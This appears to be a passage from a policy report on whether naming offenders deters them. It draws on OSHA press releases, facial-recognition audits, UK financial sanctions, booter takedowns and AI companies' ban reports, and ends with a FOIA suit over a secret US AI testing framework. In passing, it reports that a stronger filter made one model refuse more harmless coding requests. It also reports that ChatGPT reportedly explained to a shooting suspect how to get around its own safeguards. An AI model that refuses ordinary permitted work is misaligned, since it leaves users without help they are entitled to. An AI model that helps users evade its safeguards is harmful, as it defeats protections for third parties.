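| 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% that news reports usually quote is a very rough estimate, with a margin of error running from about a fifth of all violations to all of them. The study is strong evidence that publicity worked, but much weaker evidence of how well. In the 2017 draft, workplaces in other industries did not improve at any distance, as one would expect if managers only worry about news from their own industry.

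Johnson also calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 km, and finds about 30% fewer violations than it otherwise would. An inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%. So the press release has 30/48 of the effect of 311 inspections, which is the effect of roughly 200 inspections. The 2017 draft gave a figure of 40 because it counted only workplaces within 5 km.

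The comparison leaves out any effect an inspection has on the inspected workplace's neighbours. It also doesn't support replacing inspectors with press officers, because OSHA had to inspect a company and fine it heavily before it had anything to announce.

The evidence on injuries is weaker. Johnson counted the inspections that OSHA makes after a worker dies or an accident puts at least three workers in hospital. In the 2017 draft, areas around workplaces fined just above the cutoff for a press release had 47% fewer of these inspections over three years than areas around workplaces fined just below it. That drop is implausibly large, because most fines just above the cutoff never led to a press release, so each release would have had to prevent more serious accidents than normally happened in the area. A smaller drop in injuries is believable, since employers also committed fewer violations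 of the most dangerous kind.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. The $40,000 cutoff largely answers this objection, because those other things should be much the same on both sides of it. Foulke also doubted that the effect would last, but nearby workplaces still had fewer violations in the third year. His stronger objection was that a company with one large fine would make the news while a company with many small violations could escape it, even though the second might be more dangerous.

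### Why other employers reacted

Employers may have improved safety because they expected more inspections or because they feared a press release about themselves. Johnson found more evidence for the second explanation. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within 10 km where unions were relatively strong, but made no difference where they were weak. He found the same pattern when he compared states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers benefit from a union's contract without paying dues. Workers with bargaining power can use news of a dangerous factory to demand better conditions in their own. An employer without a union may also improve safety to keep one out.

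Places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways, so this is good evidence, but not proof. Employers may also have learned something about OSHA's priorities. After a press release, violations of the rules it mentioned and violations of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection. Violations of the mentioned rules were rarer to begin with, so they fell by 25%, compared with 15% for the rest.

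Business customers can react too. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings maker a week after OSHA named the company for widespread violations, according to Duke University, where Johnson works. Jordan Barab, OSHA's deputy head under Michaels, wrote that industry lawyers had repeatedly told him and Michaels that their clients hardly cared about the fines and that "what terrifies them is being mentioned in a press release" (reprinted in ISHN's *Former OSHA insider names names*).

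The companies OSHA named also seem to have improved. Later inspections found 1.4 fewer violations at companies just above the cutoff than at those just below it. But when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence for general deterrence than for specific deterrence.

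The effect depends on someone reporting the news. Small newspapers are more likely to run a story about a local factory, and among workplaces 5 to 50 km away, the effect was more than twice as large where the main newspaper had a small circulation. An AI regulator would depend less on press coverage, because there are so few frontier developers that each would hear about a fine against another within hours.

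It is less clear whether an AI company's staff would react as factory workers did. The best researchers can easily find another job, so they have bargaining power without a union. But OSHA's press releases told workers about dangers to themselves, and a model that helps criminals break into computers does not usually endanger the engineers who built it. Some would leave on principle if their company had ignored a safety rule, but Johnson's study can't show how many.

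### The policy after 2017

OSHA largely stopped naming companies when the administration changed. It published 263 press releases about enforcement in the first half of 2016 and 29 in the first half of 2017, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Strategy That Helps Prevent Injuries at Work*. Of those 29, 18 came out before President Trump's inauguration on 20 January. The law has required bank regulators to publicize enforcement actions since 1989, but no law required OSHA to do so, so officials could stop without asking Congress.

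OSHA names companies again. In July and August 2026, its *News Releases* page listed cases against a Maine pulp mill, with more than $700,000 in penalties, and a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that had exposed workers to silica dust, with $496,000. It is unclear whether OSHA still uses a fixed cutoff to decide which cases to list.

There may be fewer cases to announce. Penalties and enforcement cases fell by almost half in early 2025, according to figures cited by the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026). In July 2025 OSHA also revised its penalty discounts, so that employers it has never inspected, or whose inspections in the past five years found no serious violations, can get 20% off (US Department of Labor, 2025). If the old $40,000 cutoff for announcing penalties still applied, this discount could reduce a $48,000 penalty to $38,400, and the case could go unannounced.

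### Three companies named in a facial recognition audit

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tried something similar with AI. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, and named its makers, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The systems were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

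*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' software. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and by August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested or named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

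The follow-up shows that Amazon and Kairos were far behind in 2018, but not whether they had been catching up, because the first audit did not test them. Amazon's error rate might have been 31% all along, or it might have been 55% a year earlier. If it was 55%, Amazon had improved by 24 points without any publicity, about as much as the companies that the first audit named. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the three named companies repaired their software because of the publicity, or that Amazon and Kairos left theirs alone without it.

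Also, no company received its results privately, so the three companies might have made the same repairs after a confidential letter, much as OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws before the public knew about them. And because they knew how they had been tested, their software could have improved more on the test photographs than on the faces it would see in customers' use. Even so, all three made large repairs to the publicized fault within seven months, so the publicity very likely played some part.

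If Amazon and Kairos did ignore the first audit, they behaved differently from the factories in Johnson's study. A factory manager who read about a neighbour knew that the same inspectors could inspect his factory next. Amazon had little reason to expect that two academics would test its system. A regulator that tested every developer regularly would make the threat much more credible. All five systems are long out of date, so the results don't apply to facial recognition today.

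### What a company loses when its name comes out

Neither study estimates how much being named costs a company. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) did so for British companies in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, using share prices. For each case, they estimated how the share price would normally have moved over the three days around the announcement, given how the whole market moved. They treated any further fall as the effect of the news. They then subtracted the fine and any compensation the company had to pay, and the remainder was the reputational loss.

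Britain suited this method because its financial regulators usually said nothing until a case was over and then announced the offence and the full penalty together. British investors also rarely sue, so a fall in the share price was unlikely to reflect fear of lawsuits. Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases from 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 40 that involved a listed company and in which no earlier leak or other news distorted the result.

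| Share of the company's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Other people harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detected |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of the company's value. Armour and colleagues describe this as nearly nine times the fines, and it is about five times the fines and compensation combined. A company worth £1 billion that had cheated its customers would typically have paid about £3 million and lost another £23 million because investors expected customers and lenders to trust it less.

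The loss did not depend on the size of the fine, so regulators who can't impose large fines may still be able to do most of the damage with an announcement. Armour and colleagues also looked for signs that investors were simply writing off the profits from a practice the company would now have to stop, such as selling unsuitable mortgage products, and found none.

Investors did not react to cases in which the victims had no dealings with the company. These were mostly failures to guard against money laundering, to report trades properly or to behave honestly in the market. A saver whose bank let a criminal launder money has lost nothing herself, so she has little reason to move her account. There were only 14 such cases, so a loss of about 1% could easily have gone undetected, but the difference between the two groups was too large to be explained by chance.

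### Harm to people who are not customers

Many of the worst risks from AI fall on people who are not the developer's customers. Customers can leave if a chatbot leaks their files, but if a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the patients harmed may never have heard of the company that built it. Customers may even prefer the less safe product, because safeguards that protect other people can make a model less useful to them. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 a stronger filter in June 2026, for example, the model also refused more harmless coding requests.

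In cases like these, the reputational penalty in Becker's formula may be close to zero, which would leave the fine as almost the only deterrent. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their work, discusses the British research and concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

California's law, by contrast, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so it depends heavily on publicity. But the catastrophes it is meant to prevent would mostly kill or injure people who are not the developer's customers. Publicity might be enough to make a company keep its promises about users' data, but it is much less likely to make one spend $50 million to prevent its model from helping someone build a weapon.

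Customers sometimes punish companies for harming other people. In the weeks after BP's 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico, the company's sales volumes and profit margins fell significantly, according to research that Johnson cites. Few of the drivers who avoided its petrol stations could have been victims. But they acted only after the disaster had happened, and it was on television for months. A regulator's notice that an AI developer had skipped a test for biological risks would get far less attention.

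The British result may also understate the effect of publicity in the United States, where victims are more likely to sue. If an AI agent damages someone's computers, they can't sue the developer without knowing who it is. A public finding can also warn strangers to protect themselves, even if it costs the company nothing.

### Naming companies under investigation

If publicity can cost a company many times its fine, a regulator that names the wrong company does great harm. Britain argued about this for more than a year. In February 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over much of the work of the regulator in the share-price study, proposed announcing investigations whenever it judged that to be in the public interest. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *FCA releases recast Enforcement Guide* (2025), people expected the FCA to name many, if not most, of the firms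 it investigated, at an early stage. The proposal would have given a firm 24 hours' notice of an announcement (Jones, 2025, *FCA reveals 'exceptional circumstances' for announcing investigations into firms*).

The financial industry objected strongly. Its main concerns were damage to firms' reputations, disruption to markets and unfairness, according to *The FCA's new Enforcement Guide has landed* by Linklaters, another law firm. To illustrate the unfairness with invented numbers, suppose a regulator opens 100 investigations, names every firm at the start and eventually finds that 60 did nothing wrong. If each firm is worth £1 billion and loses 1% of its value on the announcement, the 60 innocent firms lose £600 million in total. They will recover some of this when the regulator clears them, but customers who have already left may never hear that the firms were cleared.

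Supporters of early naming can reply that investigations often take years, while customers keep buying from a firm that may be cheating them. An announcement can also bring witnesses forward, which is one reason the FCA's predecessor occasionally made one. And secrecy often fails to protect the firm. Armour and colleagues examined 83 cases against listed companies and found 28 in which some news had come out before the regulator's announcement, through press speculation, the company's own disclosure, a regulator's decision to go public or a case in another country.

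These are good arguments for naming some firms early, but not for doing it routinely. If customers are still losing money, a regulator can explain why it needs to name the firm early. The 28 cases show that the regulator should be free to confirm what people already know, but they are not a reason to name the other 55 firms.

The FCA abandoned the public-interest test in March 2025 and confirmed in June that it would keep its older rule, which allows it to name a regulated firm under investigation only in "exceptional circumstances", as the hedge-fund trade body AIMA (2025) reported approvingly. Under the new policy, which covers investigations opened from 3 June 2025, the FCA can also confirm an investigation that someone else has officially announced. It will publish more about the problems it is investigating without naming the firms, according to HSF Kramer's *Listing regime FCA approach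 to enforcement*.

An AI regulator could adopt the first two parts of this policy almost unchanged. A developer still selling a model with a dangerous fault would count as an exceptional circumstance. Anonymous reports would work less well than in finance, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was meant.

OSHA named companies after an inspection had found violations, which was later than the FCA had proposed, but often before the companies had used their right to contest the violations. Regulators in other fields wait longer before naming companies.

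| When the regulator names the company | Example |
|---|---|
| When it opens an investigation | The FCA's abandoned proposal |
| When it proposes a penalty that the company can still contest | OSHA |
| When it issues a final order | American bank regulators since 1989 |
| When any review that suspends the penalty is over | The accounting board's disciplinary cases |

Employers complained about OSHA's timing too. On his blog, Barab collected the views of people in the field, including an employers' lawyer who said the policy had "unfairly damaged the reputations of good companies". Jim Frederick, who worked for the steelworkers' union, answered that a press release was a statement of fact and that large citations were news.

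Frederick is right that the citation is a fact, but readers may take it for a verdict. Regulators could prevent this by waiting until every appeal is over, but then companies could keep their names out of the news by litigating, as accounting firms have done. OSHA's timing seems a reasonable compromise for AI developers, provided that the regulator has first tested the model or examined the records and given the company a chance to answer. If the company later wins an appeal, the regulator should tell everyone who received the first announcement.

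## Deterring people who misuse AI

OSHA could shame employers because they had workers, customers and a name that local readers recognised. Many people who misuse AI have none of these. A fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot may use a false name and live where police rarely pursue such crimes. He has no good reputation to lose, but publicity may persuade him that the police could find him.

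Disclosure may also warn a misuser that the police are looking for him, which they call tipping off. He can delete his files and open a new account under another name within an hour, whereas a large company under investigation can't easily disappear. Police therefore sometimes need complete secrecy for a while. After they shut down the illegal online market AlphaBay, many of its customers moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring it, as Vu, Kristoff and colleagues recount in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). The police could gather evidence this way only while nobody suspected the operation.

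Good measurements of what deters people from misusing AI do not seem to exist yet. But police have fought a similar trade, the sale of denial-of-service attacks, for more than a decade, and researchers have counted the attacks week by week.

### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, often to young video-game players who want to knock an opponent offline. Like a misused AI model, a booter lets people with no technical skill do something they couldn't do on their own, and if one booter closes, they can look for another.

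Many booters strengthen their attacks by bouncing traffic off badly configured computers. Researchers at Cambridge run decoys that look like these computers. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy records the time and the victim's address but does not pass on the attack. Many booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers, which gives researchers a second record to check against the first.

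In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of the decoys' records to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, given the season and the growth of the market. They found five periods when the actual number fell well below the estimate, each following some action against booters.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
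| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the largest booter, Webstresser, and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Other things were disrupting the market in the autumn of the Mirai case, so the case may overstate how effective sentencing is. In April 2017 a British court gave a teenager 24 months for running a booter that had reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks, and attacks did not fall significantly afterwards. Collier and colleagues concluded that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

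Arrests did little better. A later paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, made no significant difference to the number of attacks. The paper's revised estimate of the Webstresser effect is a 25% fall in attacks for two weeks. Part of that fall probably came from the site's closure rather than the arrests, because smaller booters had been reselling its attacks.

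Publicity can also provoke offenders. After Dutch police led the Webstresser operation, attacks on targets in the Netherlands were at more than twice the expected level for four weeks, presumably in revenge. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard in which sales on online drug markets appeared to rise after well-publicised sentences.

The researchers are rightly cautious about cause and effect, because they looked for falls in attacks first and for explanations afterwards. But attacks fell for longest when working booters became hard to find, which is disruption more than deterrence and may not need publicity. HackForums closed its booter section after an FBI agent telephoned the forum's owner. The FBI did not announce the call, and the researchers learned of it privately two years later. The FBI could hardly have telephoned thousands of anonymous teenagers, but a secret warning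 worked here because the owner, much like an AI company, was easy to identify and had a legal business to protect.

### Warnings in search results

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) showed Google advertisements to young people in Britain who searched for booters, services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The advertisements warned that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

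Attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States in 2017. During the advertising campaign, growth stopped in Britain but sped up in the United States. Collier and colleagues called the British effect "clear and lasting", but it lasted only seven or eight months. British attacks stayed level until August 2018, then jumped and began to grow again. This suggests that the warnings discouraged new buyers but did not change the minds of existing ones, and that police would have to keep paying for the advertisements because new teenagers start searching every month.

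Police in six other European countries ran similar advertisements in 2021 and 2022. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) compared attacks in those countries before and during the campaigns with attacks in similar countries that had no advertisements. Five of the seven campaigns tested had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during one campaign in Portugal and rose by 30% during one in the Netherlands. Even if no campaign had any effect, seven independent tests of this kind would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one "significant" result, so neither result is strong evidence.

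Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result may have come partly from visits that NCA officers made during the same period to the homes of young people who had bought attacks. The message may also have mattered. All the British advertisements warned about the law, whereas some of the later ones appealed to players' consciences, for example by telling them that attacks ruin games for everyone. In Norway, Google cut the campaign short by suspending the police's advertising account for breaking its rules.

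The later study could also have missed a modest effect. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the advertisements had persuaded one Dutch buyer in ten to stop, attacks on Dutch targets would have fallen by about 5%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in the study. So the British campaign may have worked, but police in other countries have not been able to repeat its success, and a warning may not be enough.

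### Bigger takedowns with shorter effects

In December 2022 the FBI and its partners seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested seven people. In May 2023 they seized another 13 addresses. Vu and colleagues, including all four researchers who wrote the 2019 study, helped the police choose the targets and measured the results using four separate records of attacks.

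After the first seizures, attacks fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. Of the 48 booters in the first round, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Many operators erased their logs before reopening, which is what police fear will happen when suspects are tipped off. The second round had almost no effect on attacks, and every booter came back.

The booters that returned had lost 80–90% of their visitors, even though most used an address very similar to their old one. So criminals can have something like a brand to lose, though these sellers became harder for customers to find rather than losing their good name. New booters or other methods of attack then seem to have met the demand.

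The two studies differ on how long a takedown reduces attacks. Collier and colleagues measured a ten-week fall after the 2018 seizures, while Vu and colleagues say that fall lasted about six weeks, similar to the effect they measured themselves. Vu and colleagues also found a significant fall around Christmas 2021 in two of their four records, when there was no takedown. Some of the fall in December 2022 may therefore have been seasonal. A large takedown probably suppresses attacks for a month or two, and repeating it does not necessarily add much.

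### What offenders believe about punishment

In Becker's formula, a penalty deters people only through their perceived chance of punishment. Criminologists long assumed that these perceptions roughly follow the facts, so that burglary looks riskier when police arrest more burglars. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) tested this assumption in *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*. They asked about 1,500 residents of 54 large American counties how likely and how severe they thought punishment was for crimes such as robbery and burglary, then compared the answers with each county's actual figures. They found little or no relationship.

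The booter trade suggests that working criminals often pay little attention to sentences too, though they have more reason to than those residents, most of whom had no plans to rob anyone. For their 2021 paper, Collier and colleagues interviewed nine people who ran booters and searched 236 chat channels, and found no discussion of sentences. Operators said that they rarely noticed court cases, and that the people police caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid. "The FBI has no control over France", one user wrote in 2018. Such people can go on believing that they are safe even if sentences double.

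A message addressed to one person is harder to ignore than a general one. One former operator told the researchers that he quit after receiving an email from American law enforcement. He said it scares people to learn that someone is actively watching them. This is only one person's account, but it shows that a private warning can deter its recipient without any publicity.

In 2018, forum users mostly mocked the British police as incapable, but their beliefs eventually shifted. Vu and colleagues found that by 2023 users talked far more about arrest and claimed far less often that booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, were legal. Attacks nevertheless recovered within weeks. One likely reason is that the forum's members were no longer among the booters' main customers, so the police may have frightened people who had already lost interest.

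### Hidden trackers and fake booters

Secrecy can deter offenders if they know it exists. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, and nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply in American cities after LoJack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. Owners who bought the device received less than a tenth of the benefit, because it also protected their neighbours' cars.

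Suppose one car in 20 has a tracker and a professional thief steals 50 cars a year. If he picks cars at random, he has a 92% chance of taking at least one with a tracker.

| What the thief knows | What he does |
|---|---|
| Which cars have trackers | Steals other cars |
| That some cars have trackers, but not which | Steals fewer cars, or gives up |
| Nothing | Steals as usual until police follow a tracker to him |

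The middle row describes a shallow secret. The other two show what goes wrong if police reveal too much or too little. In the last row, police still catch the thief, but his arrest deters others only if they hear what led police to him.

The NCA tried the same idea against booters. Around the time of the December 2022 takedown, it set up fake booter sites that showed a warning to people who registered. Police later visited a few of them. In March 2023 the agency revealed the operation so that buyers would wonder whether every other site was fake too. At least one forum user responded by advising others to avoid such sites completely.

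There is little sign that the fake sites reduced attacks. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months and then almost none. By the time the agency revealed them, attacks had already recovered from the first takedown. LoJack is better evidence for shallow secrets, and it also threatened a more serious consequence. A thief who took a car fitted with LoJack could expect the police to arrive, while most visitors to a fake booter saw only a web page.

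### What AI companies publish about bans

When an AI company catches a misuser, it usually closes his account, which is a weak penalty on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer can make $3,000 a month with a chatbot and that replacing a closed account costs him $50. Even if he is 90% sure that the company will catch him, his expected cost is $45. If he also believes there is a 2% chance that the company's evidence will lead to a prosecution, and he would pay $200,000 to avoid one, his expected cost rises by $4,000, to more than the scam would earn him.

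Misusers can also move to a different model. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. Its October 2025 report of the same name described a probably Russian influence operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. A ban by one company may therefore only move the problem, much as closing one booter did. Telling rival developers about the offender would help more than telling the public, and would be less likely to tip him off.

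OpenAI has published reports of this kind for more than two years. They are mainly case studies of who seems to have run a group of accounts and what the accounts did. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Its operators also used ChatGPT to write code that logged in to several social media platforms automatically, and to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

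Publicity works unusually well against covert influence campaigns because they depend on a false reputation. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Journalists and academics who learn that Russian accounts have been covertly promoting an institute can stop quoting it. Exposure harms propagandists in the same way that OSHA's press releases harmed employers. But a scammer with 50 disposable names loses almost nothing when a company publishes one of them.

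Companies have a good reason not to publish exactly how they detected an account, since the next offender would avoid the same mistake, but they have less reason to withhold totals. A handful of case studies chosen by the company don't show a would-be misuser how likely he is to be caught. A company could instead publish three figures for each kind of misuse: how many accounts it closed, how many it reported to the police, and how many of the closed accounts belonged to someone it had banned before, which would also show whether bans work.

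This would help only if misusers heard about it, and most of them probably don't read threat reports. The British advertisements suggest that it would be better to warn people at the moment they ask for help with a crime. A chatbot could tell a user who asks how to attack a website that this is illegal and that the company may report serious cases. Moneva and Leukfeldt's review of research on warning messages found mixed results. In one experiment, some warnings halved visits to a pornography site of borderline legality, but in other experiments warnings did not reduce computer break-ins. A chatbot's warning might deter a curious teenager, but a professional criminal would probably rephrase the request. AI companies could test this easily by showing the warning to a random half of these users and counting how many in each group try again.

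### When the police should know

If an AI company keeps a ban secret even from the police, they may have no warning before the banned user commits violence. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The case met the company's threshold for closing an account but not its higher threshold for reporting the owner. Canada's national police, the RCMP, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

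OpenAI has since lowered the higher threshold. A person planning an attack may never mention the target, weapon or date to a chatbot. O'Leary told the Canadian government that the company's criteria now allow for this, that mental health and behavioural experts help judge difficult cases, and that OpenAI would set up a direct line to the Canadian police. She also promised that the company would be transparent about its reports to law enforcement, but did not say what it would publish.

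Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province of British Columbia sued the company in California in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). That month a journalist revealed some of the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, which reportedly explained how to get around its own safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers the Canadian government's reaction. If the allegation about the global affairs team is true, OpenAI kept the case from the police to protect its image, and none of the usual arguments for secrecy would excuse that.

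Companies should not report every alarming conversation, because even a very good detection system could flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence, and the system detects 450 of them while wrongly flagging only one in every 100,000 of the others. It would produce about 5,000 false alarms, so about 11 of every 12 reports would concern someone harmless, such as a novelist or a person with frightening thoughts but no intention of acting on them. Police could not investigate all the reports properly, and people who need help might stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone.

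These numbers are a reason for careful human review before a company reports someone to the police, and a much stronger reason not to name the person publicly. An officer who receives a mistaken report can check discreetly and close the file, but a person publicly named as a possible killer may never recover. In cases of threatened violence, the company should therefore tell the police early and tell the public nothing about the individual. It should still publish its general criteria, as OpenAI has begun to do. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI has explained that automated systems flag serious cases for human review and that it may share account data with police if reviewers find a credible threat. The exact phrases and scores that trigger a review should stay secret, because someone planning violence may word his messages to avoid them.

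Closing an account alerts its owner that someone has noticed him, and he may have a second one, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect did. If a company believes that a user may be dangerous, it should contact the police before it closes the account, so that they can decide whether to act before he knows. In the meantime, the company can stop its model from helping him. Many countries similarly forbid banks to tell a customer that they have reported him for suspected money laundering.

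### Users banned by mistake

AI companies sometimes close the accounts of people who have done nothing wrong. A security engineer testing her own employer's network can look like an attacker, because both ask for ways to break in. If the AI company closes her account without explanation, she can't correct the mistake, even though she has the best evidence against the decision. If it quietly makes the model less helpful to her instead, the decision would be a deep secret, since she may not even know there is a mistake to correct.

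A detailed explanation teaches misusers how to avoid detection, as companies can point out. If a company tells a scammer that it caught him because 40 accounts shared one payment card, he will use a different card for each account next time. But it can tell him that it closed his account for suspected fraud, and give him a way to appeal, without revealing anything he could use. That would often be enough for an honest user, who could send proof of her job or her employer's permission for the test.

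A few cases justify a delay. If police are investigating, even the word "fraud" might lead a suspect to destroy evidence, so the company could wait to tell him until the police agree. The delay should have a fixed limit that only a court can extend, because otherwise both the company and the police would find it convenient to say nothing indefinitely.

When an AI company bans a user for misuse, someone other than the person who imposed the ban should decide any appeal. The company should also publish how many users appealed and how many got their accounts back. A high share of successful appeals would show that it was banning too readily. A low share would be harder to interpret, because guilty users may not bother to appeal, and innocent ones may not either if they expect nobody to read their appeals.

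## The lawsuit over the unpublished testing framework, and the role of the press

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked the agencies that hold the White House's framework for testing frontier models to release it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and sued when they didn't. So far it has received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, and a letter refusing to release the rest.

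### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August 2026, four days after an official said the framework was complete, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control office (BIS). *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government launched in July to work with AI companies to find and fix software flaws.

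FOIA gives an agency ten days to decide whether to expedite a request. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". BIS and the Treasury missed the deadline, and the science office asked for the request to be sent another way. ONCD's explanation may have been true, since the office had only proposed its own FOIA regulations in March.

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. It argued that new models were already going through the review, so the rules might become public too late for anyone to influence how officials applied them. Congress also had to decide soon whether to renew the law that protects companies when they share information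 through GOLD EAGLE.

The science office then sent 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, published on 15 September, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that the pages showed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies receive for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. An agency that agrees on what to search for can usually still claim that the law exempts what it finds from disclosure.

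ONCD sent the refusal on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal.

| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
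| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications inside the government, such as legal advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

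Outsiders still learned from the refusal that the framework is seven pages long and that officials told companies which partners they had cleared, in at least 28 messages over 12 weeks. The only document the government offered on its legal authority is a draft executive order. The index lists nothing on the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Agencies have to supply such an index in FOIA lawsuits so that the other side can contest each claim, and outsiders can use it to learn something about a secret even when the agencies release nothing.

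### Procedures without the test questions

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks only for the framework's text, terms, participants and access criteria, because the June order did not describe the framework as classified. It does not request the classified tests and thresholds.

Many of the framework's other critics also accept that some details may need to stay secret, but want the rest made public. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," he told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the free-market R Street Institute.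 The letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), conceded that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

Likewise, FOIA normally requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. ONCD said it could separate nothing from the 60 pages, which is hard to believe of the framework itself. The 30-day review period, for example, is already in the published executive order, so a sentence repeating it could hardly damage national security.

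### The government's reasons

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework is still evolving, according to the Daily Signal. The October letter said disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

The argument is strongest for the 28 messages. ONCD says officials chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted. A competitor could use those lists to poach customers, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose targets. Breaking into a poorly defended partner may be the easiest way to reach a model that isn't yet public. Companies might also stop sharing such lists if they expected newspapers to publish them.

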